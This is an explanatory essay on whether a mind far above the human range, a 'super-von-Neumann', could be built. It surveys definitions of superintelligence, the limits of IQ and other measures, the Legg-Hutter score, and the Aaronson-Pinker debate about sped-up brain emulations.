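# Can intelligence far above the human range be built? The question of a "super-von-Neumann"

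## What is being asked, and why von Neumann is the yardstick

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could build one. Some regard it as a hard engineering problem that ordinary methods could solve. Others think that the most capable people already come near the best thinking any mind could do, or that no machine can think as people do. Much of the debate uses the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) as a point of comparison, and a machine well beyond his ability is informally called a "super-von-Neumann".

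The term "super-von-Neumann" has no agreed definition. Some writers use it to mean a mind with von Neumann's abilities running a thousand times faster, some many von Neumanns working together, and some a system that would immediately see things he never could have. The most useful sense is probably a single system that is clearly better at thinking than the most gifted human, both in von Neumann's kind of work and in most other kinds. The human range on a given task is the spread of ability from an ordinary person to the most gifted. A system slightly above the top of that range on most tasks would be a super-von-Neumann, but it would still fall well short of superintelligence, which requires greatly exceeding the best people.

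### Four questions that people run together

A mind far above the human range could be possible in principle even if people could not build it, because a design can exist without anyone being able to find it. It is possible in principle if some arrangement of matter could think that well, which is a matter for physics, logic and perhaps the philosophy of mind. Whether people can build it also depends on money, skill and time. Evolution produced the human brain without any understanding, but it took hundreds of millions of years, so its success does not show that engineers can match or surpass the result in a useful amount of time.

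How far a mind could surpass ours may well depend on the kind of work. Every task has an upper limit, which is the best performance any system could reach with the information and resources available. In noughts and crosses, an attentive child already plays at the limit, since correct play by both sides always ends in a draw, and a superintelligence would do no better. Nobody knows where the limit lies for research mathematics or for planning a war.

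The last question is whether building a superintelligence would first require another superintelligence. On the direct route, people would build it using tools no smarter than themselves. On the stepwise route, each generation of AI would design a somewhat smarter one until the result was a superintelligence.

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Showing that a faster brain would break no law of physics does not show that anyone can make one. Someone who believes that engineers will soon build a machine better than every living mathematician may also believe that it will be only a little better, because mathematics has less room for improvement than people suppose. Someone else can accept that intelligence far above the human range is possible, yet think that human designers will never build it without help. Two people who argue over whether superintelligence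 is "possible" are often arguing about different questions on this list.

### Who von Neumann was

Von Neumann's achievements were extraordinary for one person. He grew up in Budapest and in 1926 finished both a degree in chemical engineering and a doctorate in mathematics. He gave set theory one of its systems of axioms and quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical form. With the economist Oskar Morgenstern he wrote the 1944 book that established game theory, the mathematics of conflict and bargaining. He helped to design early electronic computers, worked on the first weather forecasts calculated by computer, and produced a theory of machines that copy themselves before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He also worked on the implosion method for the atomic bomb. Other people had the idea, and his main contribution was to the shaped explosive charges that made it work. *Passing of a Great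 Mind* (Blair, 1957), his obituary in *Life* magazine, overstates his role by crediting him as the method's principal discoverer.

The best evidence about von Neumann's mind comes from people who were themselves near the top of the human range. Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics, knew him from school, shared an office with him and wrote papers with him. In a 1984 interview for Princeton University's *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s* (1985), Wigner called him "a five times more able mathematician than I was." He recalled once reading a striking theorem but not its proof. Von Neumann offered to prove it and asked whether Wigner knew each of six other theorems. Wigner knew three, and in the course of the conversation von Neumann built a proof that used only those three.

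The most famous compliment to von Neumann came from Hans Bethe, who directed the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, where the United States developed the atomic bomb. Blair quotes him as having sometimes wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated "a species superior to that of man". The remark seems to have become stronger over time. Forty years later, in an internet mailing list post titled *Biographies of Von Neumann. Was he a new species?*, Clark (1997) copied out a blurb by Bethe from the jacket of a von Neumann biography, where "sometimes wondered" had become "always thought". Both versions are a friend's tribute, useful as evidence of how large the gap felt to a very able physicist who knew him, but not as a measurement of it.

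Some of the other stories deserve more suspicion. In one, scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, spend two hours explaining a problem too complex for any existing computer, and von Neumann solves it in his head and suggests lunch. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a recent biography, points out that the story comes from the *Life* obituary, which gives no source. He contrasts it with a better-attested story from the mathematician Herman Goldstine, who wrote that von Neumann recited the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* to him from memory until Goldstine told him to stop.

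Stories about von Neumann's arithmetic are a good test of his legend. According to Blair, he could divide one eight-digit number by another in his head at the age of six. Wigner, in the Princeton University interview, remembered challenging the adult von Neumann to multiply two five-digit numbers. Von Neumann went to the corner, muttered for about five minutes and came back with a wrong answer. Both stories could be true, but only the second comes from an eyewitness.

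Von Neumann usually stands for the top of human intelligence, but Wigner, a close friend, thought his greatest strength was quickness. In a passage from his memoirs that appears in *On John von Neumann*, Wigner says that no other scientist he knew, including Heisenberg and Dirac, had so quick and acute a mind. He then says that Einstein's understanding was deeper and that von Neumann "never produced anything as original" as relativity. A colleague of Einstein and von Neumann at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton similarly told Blair that Einstein would think about something for years, while von Neumann either solved a problem right away or not at all. Blair adds that problems von Neumann cared about, such as game theory, held him for much longer.

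### Why forecasters compare machines with him

Von Neumann became the benchmark largely because of his breadth. Claims about superintelligence cover nearly all cognitive work, so a genius in one field is a poor stand-in, whereas von Neumann did first-rate work in pure mathematics, physics, economics, computing and weapons design. People who write about AI also know and value these subjects. And a person is easier to picture than a score, particularly since intelligence tests rank people against other people and are of little use above the highest scorers.

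Von Neumann also shows that intelligence at his level is physically possible. His brain was about a litre and a half of ordinary neurons, grown from a combination of ordinary human genes. In online discussions of AI, people often argue from this that if blind inheritance produced one von Neumann from slow neurons, engineers should eventually be able to produce a thousand of them running a thousand times faster. A common reply is that the genes were not a random draw and were shaped by evolution over a very long time. The reply seems right, but it bears on whether people can build such a system, not on whether one is possible in principle.

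Other participants in those discussions would rather use Alexander Grothendieck (1928–2014), who rebuilt algebraic geometry on new foundations and whose gifts were almost the reverse of von Neumann's. Grothendieck worked by finding a level of abstraction at which a hard problem became easy. As a student he reinvented a good part of measure theory without knowing it existed. He was bad at calculation, and a well-known story has him offering 57 as an example of a prime number (it is 3 times 19). A machine that is fast, broad and has an enormous memory looks impressive by von Neumann's standard, but to meet Grothendieck's it would have to come up with the concepts that later mathematicians work in, and speed might count for rather little.

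The objection is fair, and Wigner, a much better source, supports it in his remarks about Einstein. The top of the human range is a collection of people, each the best at something. If a super-von-Neumann has to beat the most gifted human in *most* kinds of work, being quicker than von Neumann is not enough. It has to beat von Neumann at his own work, Grothendieck at abstraction, and Einstein at physical insight.

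### Good's machine and Bostrom's three kinds

The oldest definition of superhuman machine intelligence still in wide use comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, sometimes cited as 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because the definition covers "all" activities and "any" man, such a machine would outdo every genius at what that genius does best.

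Good then argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can, including better versions of itself. The result would be what he called an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make. One weakness in this argument is that it compares the machine with "any man", while thousands of people work together to design a modern computer. A machine that outclassed each of them individually might still not outclass the whole industry.

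The current sense of "superintelligence" comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition has varied over the years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His short piece for Edge, a website of essays by scientists, keeps the comparison with "the best human brains". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the machine with humans in general, a much lower standard if read literally. Most of the dispute makes sense only under the stricter standard, since many people greatly outperform the average person and nobody calls them superintelligent.

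The book also divides superintelligence into three kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person would. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind.

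A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many very general fields. It does best on work that can be split into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. If the members communicated closely enough, calling the result one mind or many would be largely a matter of taste.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better at each step. It could do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, no matter how many of them try. The usual comparison is with animals. A chimpanzee would not learn algebra even if it had a thousand years.

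Many people who think that human reasoning is close to the limit grant that a machine could reason faster, or that a million copies could get through more work, but deny that quality superintelligence is possible. Bostrom replies, roughly, that the distinction matters less over time, because any one of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

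Human-level AI is AI that does cognitive work about as well as a capable human professional. Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff might last days or months, and a slow one might last decades.

### The main positions

Bostrom holds that minds far above the human range are clearly possible. His Edge piece cites the speed of hardware, the room for better architectures and learning methods, and the ease of copying a machine with everything it knows. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are already "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind could, so a machine could exceed them only in speed and memory. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that human mathematical understanding is not a computation, so no computer, however large, will ever have it. As for how such machines would be built, Good expected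 people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and that machine to build the later ones. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1966 that a rapid evolution would begin once people had devised programs that could really improve themselves, which is close to the stepwise route.

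## How a level above the greatest human genius can be defined

Anyone who claims that a machine could be far more intelligent than von Neumann needs a scale for measuring how intelligent he was. People have proposed several, but each works only over a limited range, which usually ends near the top of human ability.

### IQ is a rank among people

An IQ score shows where a person ranks among people of the same age. Test designers give questions to a sample of people, rank the results, and fit them to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About one person in 44 scores 130 or higher, which is two standard deviations above average.

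On this scale, the top person among 8 billion is about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ near 195. A machine with an "IQ of 10,000" would be 660 standard deviations above it. The bell curve puts the frequency of such a score at one in a number with more than 94,000 digits, and no population of that size exists in which to rank the machine. The score also can't mean that the machine is a hundred times as intelligent as an average person, just as an IQ of 150 doesn't mean 50% more intelligence than an IQ of 100, because IQ points are not amounts of anything.

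In practice the scale stops working at scores far below 195. Publishers usually calibrate an adult test on a few thousand people. Only about one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160, four standard deviations above the mean, or higher, so the sample will probably contain nobody at that level, and any higher score is a guess based on the shape of the curve. Many of the IQs above 200 in popular books come from an older method, which divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who answered like a typical ten-year-old scored 200. The method makes no sense for adults, because mental ability doesn't keep rising in proportion to age.

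Rank on an IQ test is also a loose guide to rank in any particular skill. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. Roughly 80 million people would score at least as high.

IQ scores are an even less reliable guide to the intelligence of machines. IQ tests are informative about people because someone who is good at short puzzles tends to be good at other things too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), points out that researchers established this correlation in only one species. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can already score above the human average on such tests, but this does not show that they can do whatever else a person with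 the same score can do.

### Multiples of the human gap

Some forecasters have tried to define superintelligence using the human range as the unit. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of how fast AI might improve, defines it as a system that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by a gap "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional". The model also defines a narrower milestone, the "superintelligent AI researcher", which needs the same kind of lead only in AI research, measured against the gap between the top and median researchers at a leading AI company.

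"2x greater" could mean either twice or three times as large. The project's formula makes it twice:

s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median human)]

Here s is the number of standard deviations above the median, so the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is.

It is hard to find s for a machine that beats everyone. The project imagines drawing more and more people from whatever process produced the real ones, as though from parallel Earths. It then finds what fraction of them the machine would beat and uses the bell curve to convert that fraction into standard deviations. In a company with 1,000 researchers, the best should be about 3.1 standard deviations up, so a superintelligent AI researcher would be three times as far up, at about 9.3. A human that good would turn up roughly once in a hundred billion billion draws. The same calculation for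 the top person in 8 billion gives 19 standard deviations, or an IQ of about 385.

This definition still ranks machines against people, with imaginary people added at the top, and it depends heavily on ability following the bell curve far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Human ability may well have a biological ceiling. If it does, any machine above that ceiling would beat every person on every parallel Earth, and the formula would place it infinitely many standard deviations up. A machine just above the ceiling would then count as superintelligent, along with one far above it.

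Where a task has a good scale, measuring performance instead of rank avoids this problem. Chess ratings are a good scale because the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points. Suppose the median professional is rated 2,500 and the champion 2,850. The champion would take about 88 per cent of the points in a match between them. A machine whose lead over the champion was twice the champion's lead over the median professional would be rated 3,550 and would take about 98 per cent of the points from the champion. This gives "far better than the best human" a clear and testable meaning. But no machine could meet a definition based on such gaps when the best humans are already near the upper limit of a task. If the median professional gets 90 questions out of 100 right on a test and the best gets 99, the machine would need to score 117.

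The definition also depends on who counts as the median professional. Some professions admit only very able people, which would make the gap between the median and the best look small. The project therefore uses an imaginary median, the level the middle person would reach if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained professionally for the task. The factor of two is also a convention. The project sets a milestone between human-level AI and superintelligence, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A super-von-Neumann would fall between that milestone and full superintelligence.

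### Beating a whole research field

Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with individual people. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), compares superintelligence with organised groups instead. Under its definition, a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and this has to hold for virtually all tasks. It should also finish in a tenth of the time or less.

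The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues include this condition because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would keep raising the standard for "better than humans". With unlimited tools, the experts could even build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and then no machine would ever count as better than people.

This definition requires far more than von Neumann's level of ability. He could not have replaced a whole research field, and a machine clearly better than him at everything might not be able to either. A direct test is also unrealistic, because it would require assembling tens of thousands of experts for a decade and denying them newer computers. A judge would have to estimate what such a group would achieve, perhaps from what real fields have done in ten years.

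### A score over every computable task

All of these definitions use people as the yardstick. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that makes no reference to people at all. They begin with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action.
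- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. The rewards are what set the goal.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. The definition allows only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
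- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that one adds up the results over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, including those that involve chance.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change strategy. The game is a single environment in the sum, and it gets a comparatively large weight because it is simple.

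The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Under this weighting, agents that expect simple patterns score higher.

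No agent can score more than 1. Legg and Hutter measure complexity in a programming code where no program is the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1, and no agent can earn more than 1 in any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent, achieves the highest score any agent can. At every step, it considers all the environments that fit its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works through every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

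So by this measure intelligence cannot increase without limit. If von Neumann's score were more than half of AIXI's, nothing could be twice as intelligent as he was. Nobody knows what he would have scored. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not do especially well compared with some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can calculate K. If one could, someone could write a second program that goes through all strings of ones and zeros in order until it finds one with a complexity above a million bits, and prints it. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long. But it would be a description of the string, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits. The contradiction shows that the first program cannot exist. *An Approximation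 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that one can get closer and closer to the true value without ever reaching it. In practice, a tester would try an agent in a sample of randomly generated environments and add up the weighted results.

The weights are a bigger problem than the mathematics. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a million times as much as one that takes 30. Legg and Hutter accept that this puts Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. The table program can learn basic patterns in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess, so the ranking seems reasonable for a measure of generality. But von Neumann differed from an ordinary mathematician in his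 performance on very complex problems, and these have almost no weight, so the Legg-Hutter score might barely distinguish the two.

The way the score assigns weights has also drawn objections. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple, but they have no complete solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. This objection has some force, because the problems people most want solved may not have short descriptions.

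Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, take from the score the idea that intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at the far end, but they do not use the score literally. They informally describe human-level AI and superintelligence as regions on that continuum.

### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system might prove theorems no mathematician can prove, negotiate about as well as an average person, and do worse than most adults at games it has never seen before. Its scores, in standard deviations from the human average, might be +7 for proofs, 0 for negotiation and −1.5 for new games.

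The system would score at the top of an IQ test made up of mathematical reasoning, but not on a test that gave the three skills equal weight. Most tests cannot measure anything above +4, so its skill at proofs would count as +4 and its average would be about +0.8. That is an IQ of around 112, which one person in five exceeds. If the system became a thousand times better at proofs, this score would not change.

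The other measures differ as well. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) treats human thinking as a collection of distinct abilities and defines general intelligence as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The imagined system fails that standard because of the games. Its Legg-Hutter score would probably be low too, since that score measures something very close to learning an unfamiliar game from scratch.

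| Measure | Verdict on the imagined system |
|---|---|
| IQ test of mathematical reasoning | Top of the scale |
| IQ-style average of the three skills | Somewhat above average |
| Gap definition, for mathematics alone | Superintelligent, if the lead is large enough |
| Gap definition, for virtually all tasks | Not superintelligent |
| Beating large groups of experts at virtually all tasks | Not superintelligent |
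| Matching a well-educated adult across the board | Below human level |
| Legg-Hutter score | Probably low, perhaps below an ordinary adult |

Everyone in this example agrees on what the system can do, but their verdicts differ because each measure weights proofs, negotiation and games differently. The system is not a super-von-Neumann, since it beats the most gifted human in only one kind of work.

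### The case against any single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think disagreements like this can't be resolved. Any formula that combines many abilities into one number has to weight them, and no set of weights is the correct one. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different number. They also object to using people as the standard. Humans find language easy and abstract logic hard, and a scale based on humans will give the most weight to whatever people happen to be good at.

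They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. One of their examples is an image-recognition program, which can identify objects reliably under a huge range of conditions and still make an absurd mistake when someone alters a picture in ways no human eye can detect. If intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake only reveals a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people, whereas if intelligence were a single quantity, the mistake might show that the program was far below human level. By the same reasoning, an excellent result on one kind of test is no evidence of general superiority.

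One sceptical view in cognitive science treats "general intelligence" as an empty phrase. On this view, intelligence is the use of information to reach a goal in some environment. A winning chess move is a mistake for a parent trying to let a child win, and a bidding strategy that makes money in one kind of auction loses it in another. There would then be as many intelligences as combinations of goals and environments. Engineers could keep building better devices for particular jobs, but no device would be intelligent in general.

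The first part is hard to deny, and the Legg-Hutter formula already includes it, since V always depends on the environment as well as the agent. The conclusion also depends on the premise that being good at one job has little to do with being good at another. But a system that learned quickly, remembered everything and reasoned without error would have an advantage at many jobs.

Kevin Kelly argues for something like that premise in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He denies that intelligence is a single scale, with animals below people and machines about to pass them. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs,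 so a mind that does everything will always do each thing worse than a specialist would.

The trade-off argument is sound for a fixed number of neurons, since devoting more of them to recognising faces leaves fewer for everything else. But a machine can be larger than a brain, and a general system can contain specialised systems or use external ones, as a mathematician uses a calculator. Kelly's claim that the phrase is meaningless is also hard to reconcile with his own essay, which lists possible minds that would be superior to ours in some way, starting with a mind like a human one but faster.

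In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander answers people who say that "intelligence" is not a real thing by comparing it to strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he could lift more, grip harder and beat her at wrestling. People use one word for these abilities because they usually go together, and the word does not require some essence of strength. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might be the better boxer and the other the better weightlifter. In the same way, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but it is probably pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

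Alexander then argues that mental abilities are about as strongly correlated as physical ones. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that each score exactly determined the other. The grip strengths of a person's two hands have a correlation of 0.76. He says the pattern extends beyond people, since chimpanzees outdo cows at many different things and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT.

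This seems enough to show that the word means something. It is less help in defining "above the greatest genius", because correlations are least useful among the very best. With a correlation of 0.72, people four standard deviations above average in verbal ability (one person in 30,000) will on average be only about 2.9 above average in mathematics (one in 500), if the correlation holds that far up. So the best person in one field is usually not the best in another.

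Abilities also may not correlate in machines the way they do in people. People all have the same kind of brain, and those who are healthy and well educated tend to do better at everything. If larger AI models improve at most things together, that is a good reason to call one model more intelligent than another, but it doesn't provide a way to weigh a model's mix of strengths and weaknesses against a person's.

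Alexander's reply therefore works well for large differences in intelligence but badly for small ones. If a full superintelligence's abilities had all grown together, comparing it with von Neumann would be like comparing Tyson with the grandmother. Comparing von Neumann with a machine slightly better than him at most things and worse at some would be like comparing Tyson with Schwarzenegger, and people could argue indefinitely about which was more intelligent. A single scale is least useful around the point where AI passes the best humans.

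### Better at every task

These objections don't apply to a system that is better than the best person at every task. Its average will be higher than any human's whatever weights anyone chooses, because its score on every task is higher. Two formulas might give it scores of 3.56 and 812, but it would rank above every human on both. To make this comparison, we only need to know which performance is better on each task, not how much negotiation is worth one good proof.

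To count as above the greatest human genius, a machine should never do worse than the best person at each task, and should usually do much better. Comparing it with von Neumann alone is not enough. The standard is "never worse" rather than "always better" because some games, like noughts and crosses, can end in a draw.

Even then, "every task" cannot mean every conceivable task, as another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows. Someone lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the questioner shoots a player who says yes. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and live. For any way of behaving, however intelligent, someone can invent a situation that punishes it. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI,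 though optimal, does not get the highest reward in every individual environment. The tasks have to be ones that people care about, and success at them must not be mostly luck.

Real systems will probably have exceptions even on that list, which is why most definitions of superintelligence say "virtually all" or "nearly all". The choice of weights then matters again, though less than before. Suppose each task is scored from 0 to 1. A machine beats the best people by 0.1 on tasks that carry 95 per cent of the weight, and scores 0 on the rest, where people score 1. Its weighted average is still 0.045 higher than theirs. If the tasks it fails carried 10 per cent of the weight, its average would be 0.01 lower. A few weaknesses therefore matter less when the machine's lead on other tasks is larger.

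Whether anyone will build a machine with so few weaknesses is separate from the question of definition, and the critics have made predictions about it too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as brains and computers differ in design. They may be right, but this does not follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions, because a machine could be ahead in all of them. Particular weaknesses have also been poor evidence for the prediction. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* cited a model that wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269, and a commenter reported that a model released the next day got it right.

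Defining a higher level of intelligence as being better at every task leaves open how much better, because there is still no general unit of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially needs some quantity on its vertical axis. Particular tasks do have units: a machine can be 700 rating points better at chess, make a tenth as many errors in diagnosis, or finish in a day a proof that would take a mathematician three years. "A thousand times as intelligent as von Neumann" has no definite meaning until someone names the task and the unit, whereas "the same thinking as von Neumann, a thousand times faster" is definite because the unit is time.

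## The argument from a faster, copied human mind

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that superintelligence is possible, though he admitted that he had no principled definition of it. He was answering the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning because intelligence is a collection of mechanisms rather than a quantity. In place of a definition, Aaronson described a machine that would say whatever Albert Einstein would have said in any situation, but would think a thousand times faster.

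Someone who gave this machine the physics of 1904 would get special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. After a year the machine would have had the thoughts that Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak. Aaronson then adds sped-up versions of von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to talk to thousands of copies of themselves and of others. His argument goes roughly like this:

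1. Thinking is a form of computation.
2. A computer could therefore, in principle, run an emulation of Einstein's brain that thinks as he did.
3. Anyone who can run a computation can, in principle, run it a thousand times faster and make copies of it.
4. A large community of sped-up great thinkers would soon lead all intellectual work.
5. Almost anyone would call such a community superintelligent.
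6. So superintelligence is possible in principle, and whether people can build it is an engineering question.

Nobody has a usable scan of Einstein's brain, but the argument is only about what is possible in principle. The emulation could also work with human physicists. Aaronson puts it in a comfortable simulated study, where it can propose experiments to them. Because it would think so much faster than they do, a day's wait for their answer would feel like nearly three years.

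The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already argued from brain emulation, but more cautiously. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be a human-level AI. He does not think emulation alone would lead to greater intelligence, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a more intelligent one. He also stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. Aaronson reaches a stronger conclusion only because he does count speed and the number of copies, so the question is how much these add.

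### Pinker's objections

People who deny that thought is computation will reject the argument at its first step. Pinker accepts that step but doubts that a faster Einstein would achieve much, because "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Where Einstein's judgement was poor, speeding him up would only produce the same advice sooner. He judged quantum physics poorly, and in the early 1950s he declared that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. The same applies to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with atomic bombs unless it submitted to a world government.

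This objection seems right about a single emulation. A very fast Einstein would be superhuman in one part of physics and ordinary elsewhere. The objection is weaker against a community that includes the best person in every field. But that community would have no better political judgement than its best member, and in areas where no human has good judgement, it might just reach bad conclusions faster.

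Pinker's second objection is that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so making the search faster by a constant factor hardly helps. Suppose writing down the correct theory takes 100 bits. There are 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30. A machine that checks a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to check them all, and one a thousand times faster would need 40 billion, about three times the age of the universe. In the same time, the faster machine could handle theories only ten bits longer. Pinker concludes that progress depends on better thinking rather than speed, because the search has to be directed to the small part of the space where true theories are likely to be.

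Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". Einstein did not go through every possible theory, and an emulation of him would have whatever shortcuts he had. Einstein found special relativity in far less than a lifetime, and the emulation would find it in a thousandth of the time he took. Aaronson could have imagined a machine with better shortcuts than Einstein's, but he chose an emulation to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible.

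Aaronson is right about the discoveries that Einstein made. A weaker version of Pinker's objection still applies to later discoveries, whose difficulty may grow faster than the shortcuts can reduce it. Suppose that Einstein's first great discovery takes ten years of thought and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. He makes two in a fifty-year career. An emulation running a thousand times faster has 50,000 years to think in the same period, and makes twelve. Twelve such discoveries would transform physics, but the thousandfold increase in speed would have produced only six times as many.

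In the comments on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution. That scientist would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Yet Einstein was not a thousand times as intelligent as that scientist, and might not even have beaten him on an IQ test. Davis concluded that whatever made Einstein exceptional has little to do with speed, and that nobody can be confident how much more a faster Einstein would have produced after general relativity.

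Aaronson replied that he had not meant to rely on a lone genius. He asked Davis to imagine a community of great thinkers producing prize-winning novels and research papers at the click of a button. Did Davis think this was impossible, possible but never going to happen, or likely but not worth calling "superintelligence"? If Davis meant only the last, they were arguing about a word. Davis answered that a great novel comes from a lifetime of experience. A sped-up Jane Austen of 1813 could have finished *Pride and Prejudice* sooner, but she might not have been able to write *Emma* at the next click.

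### What more time bought Einstein

Aaronson thought Einstein might have done little more with a thousand years than he did with one lifetime, but considered this a radical assumption. In 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years*, a theoretical physicist takes that possibility seriously. Nobody can observe Einstein working for a thousand years, but we have a record of the 76 he lived. After developing general relativity, he worked out some of its consequences and posed problems that deepened the understanding of quantum mechanics. He then spent decades on a unified theory of physics and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress.

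The physicist doubts that age explains this, because older theorists without dementia don't seem much worse at thinking than younger ones. He believes Einstein's background, temperament and interests suited a particular set of problems, but by the end were leading him towards a theory that was never going to work. Einstein might have continued in the same direction even with another thousand years.

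Einstein's life is only one case, so it is not much evidence. He was also trying to unify gravity with electromagnetism when physicists were only beginning to learn about the forces inside the atomic nucleus, so he may have lacked data as much as ideas. The operators of an emulation could restart it as the Einstein of 1905, give it different books, and see whether it developed different ideas.

The physicist accepts Aaronson's conclusion for an emulated population of scientists that kept producing new geniuses, because such a population would keep making progress. Einstein working alone for a century would not have produced the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, which came from a century of work by many physicists.

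This would take more than copying one person, though. A thousand Einsteins would begin with the same background and interests, and might all reach the same dead end. The emulators would need many different people to copy, or would have to simulate children growing up, which requires a model of how brains develop as well as a scan of an adult. The speedup would at least shorten 25 years of education to about nine days.

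### Waiting for the world

Pinker's third objection is that science depends on particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which produce data at the world's pace. Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. How much it would speed up science depends on how much of the work consists of waiting:

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / k)

Here w is the share of research time that scientists spend waiting for experiments and other outside events, and k is how many times faster they think. If w is 10 per cent and k is 1,000, the denominator is 0.1 + 0.0009, and research goes about 9.9 times faster. If w is 1 per cent, it goes about 91 times faster.

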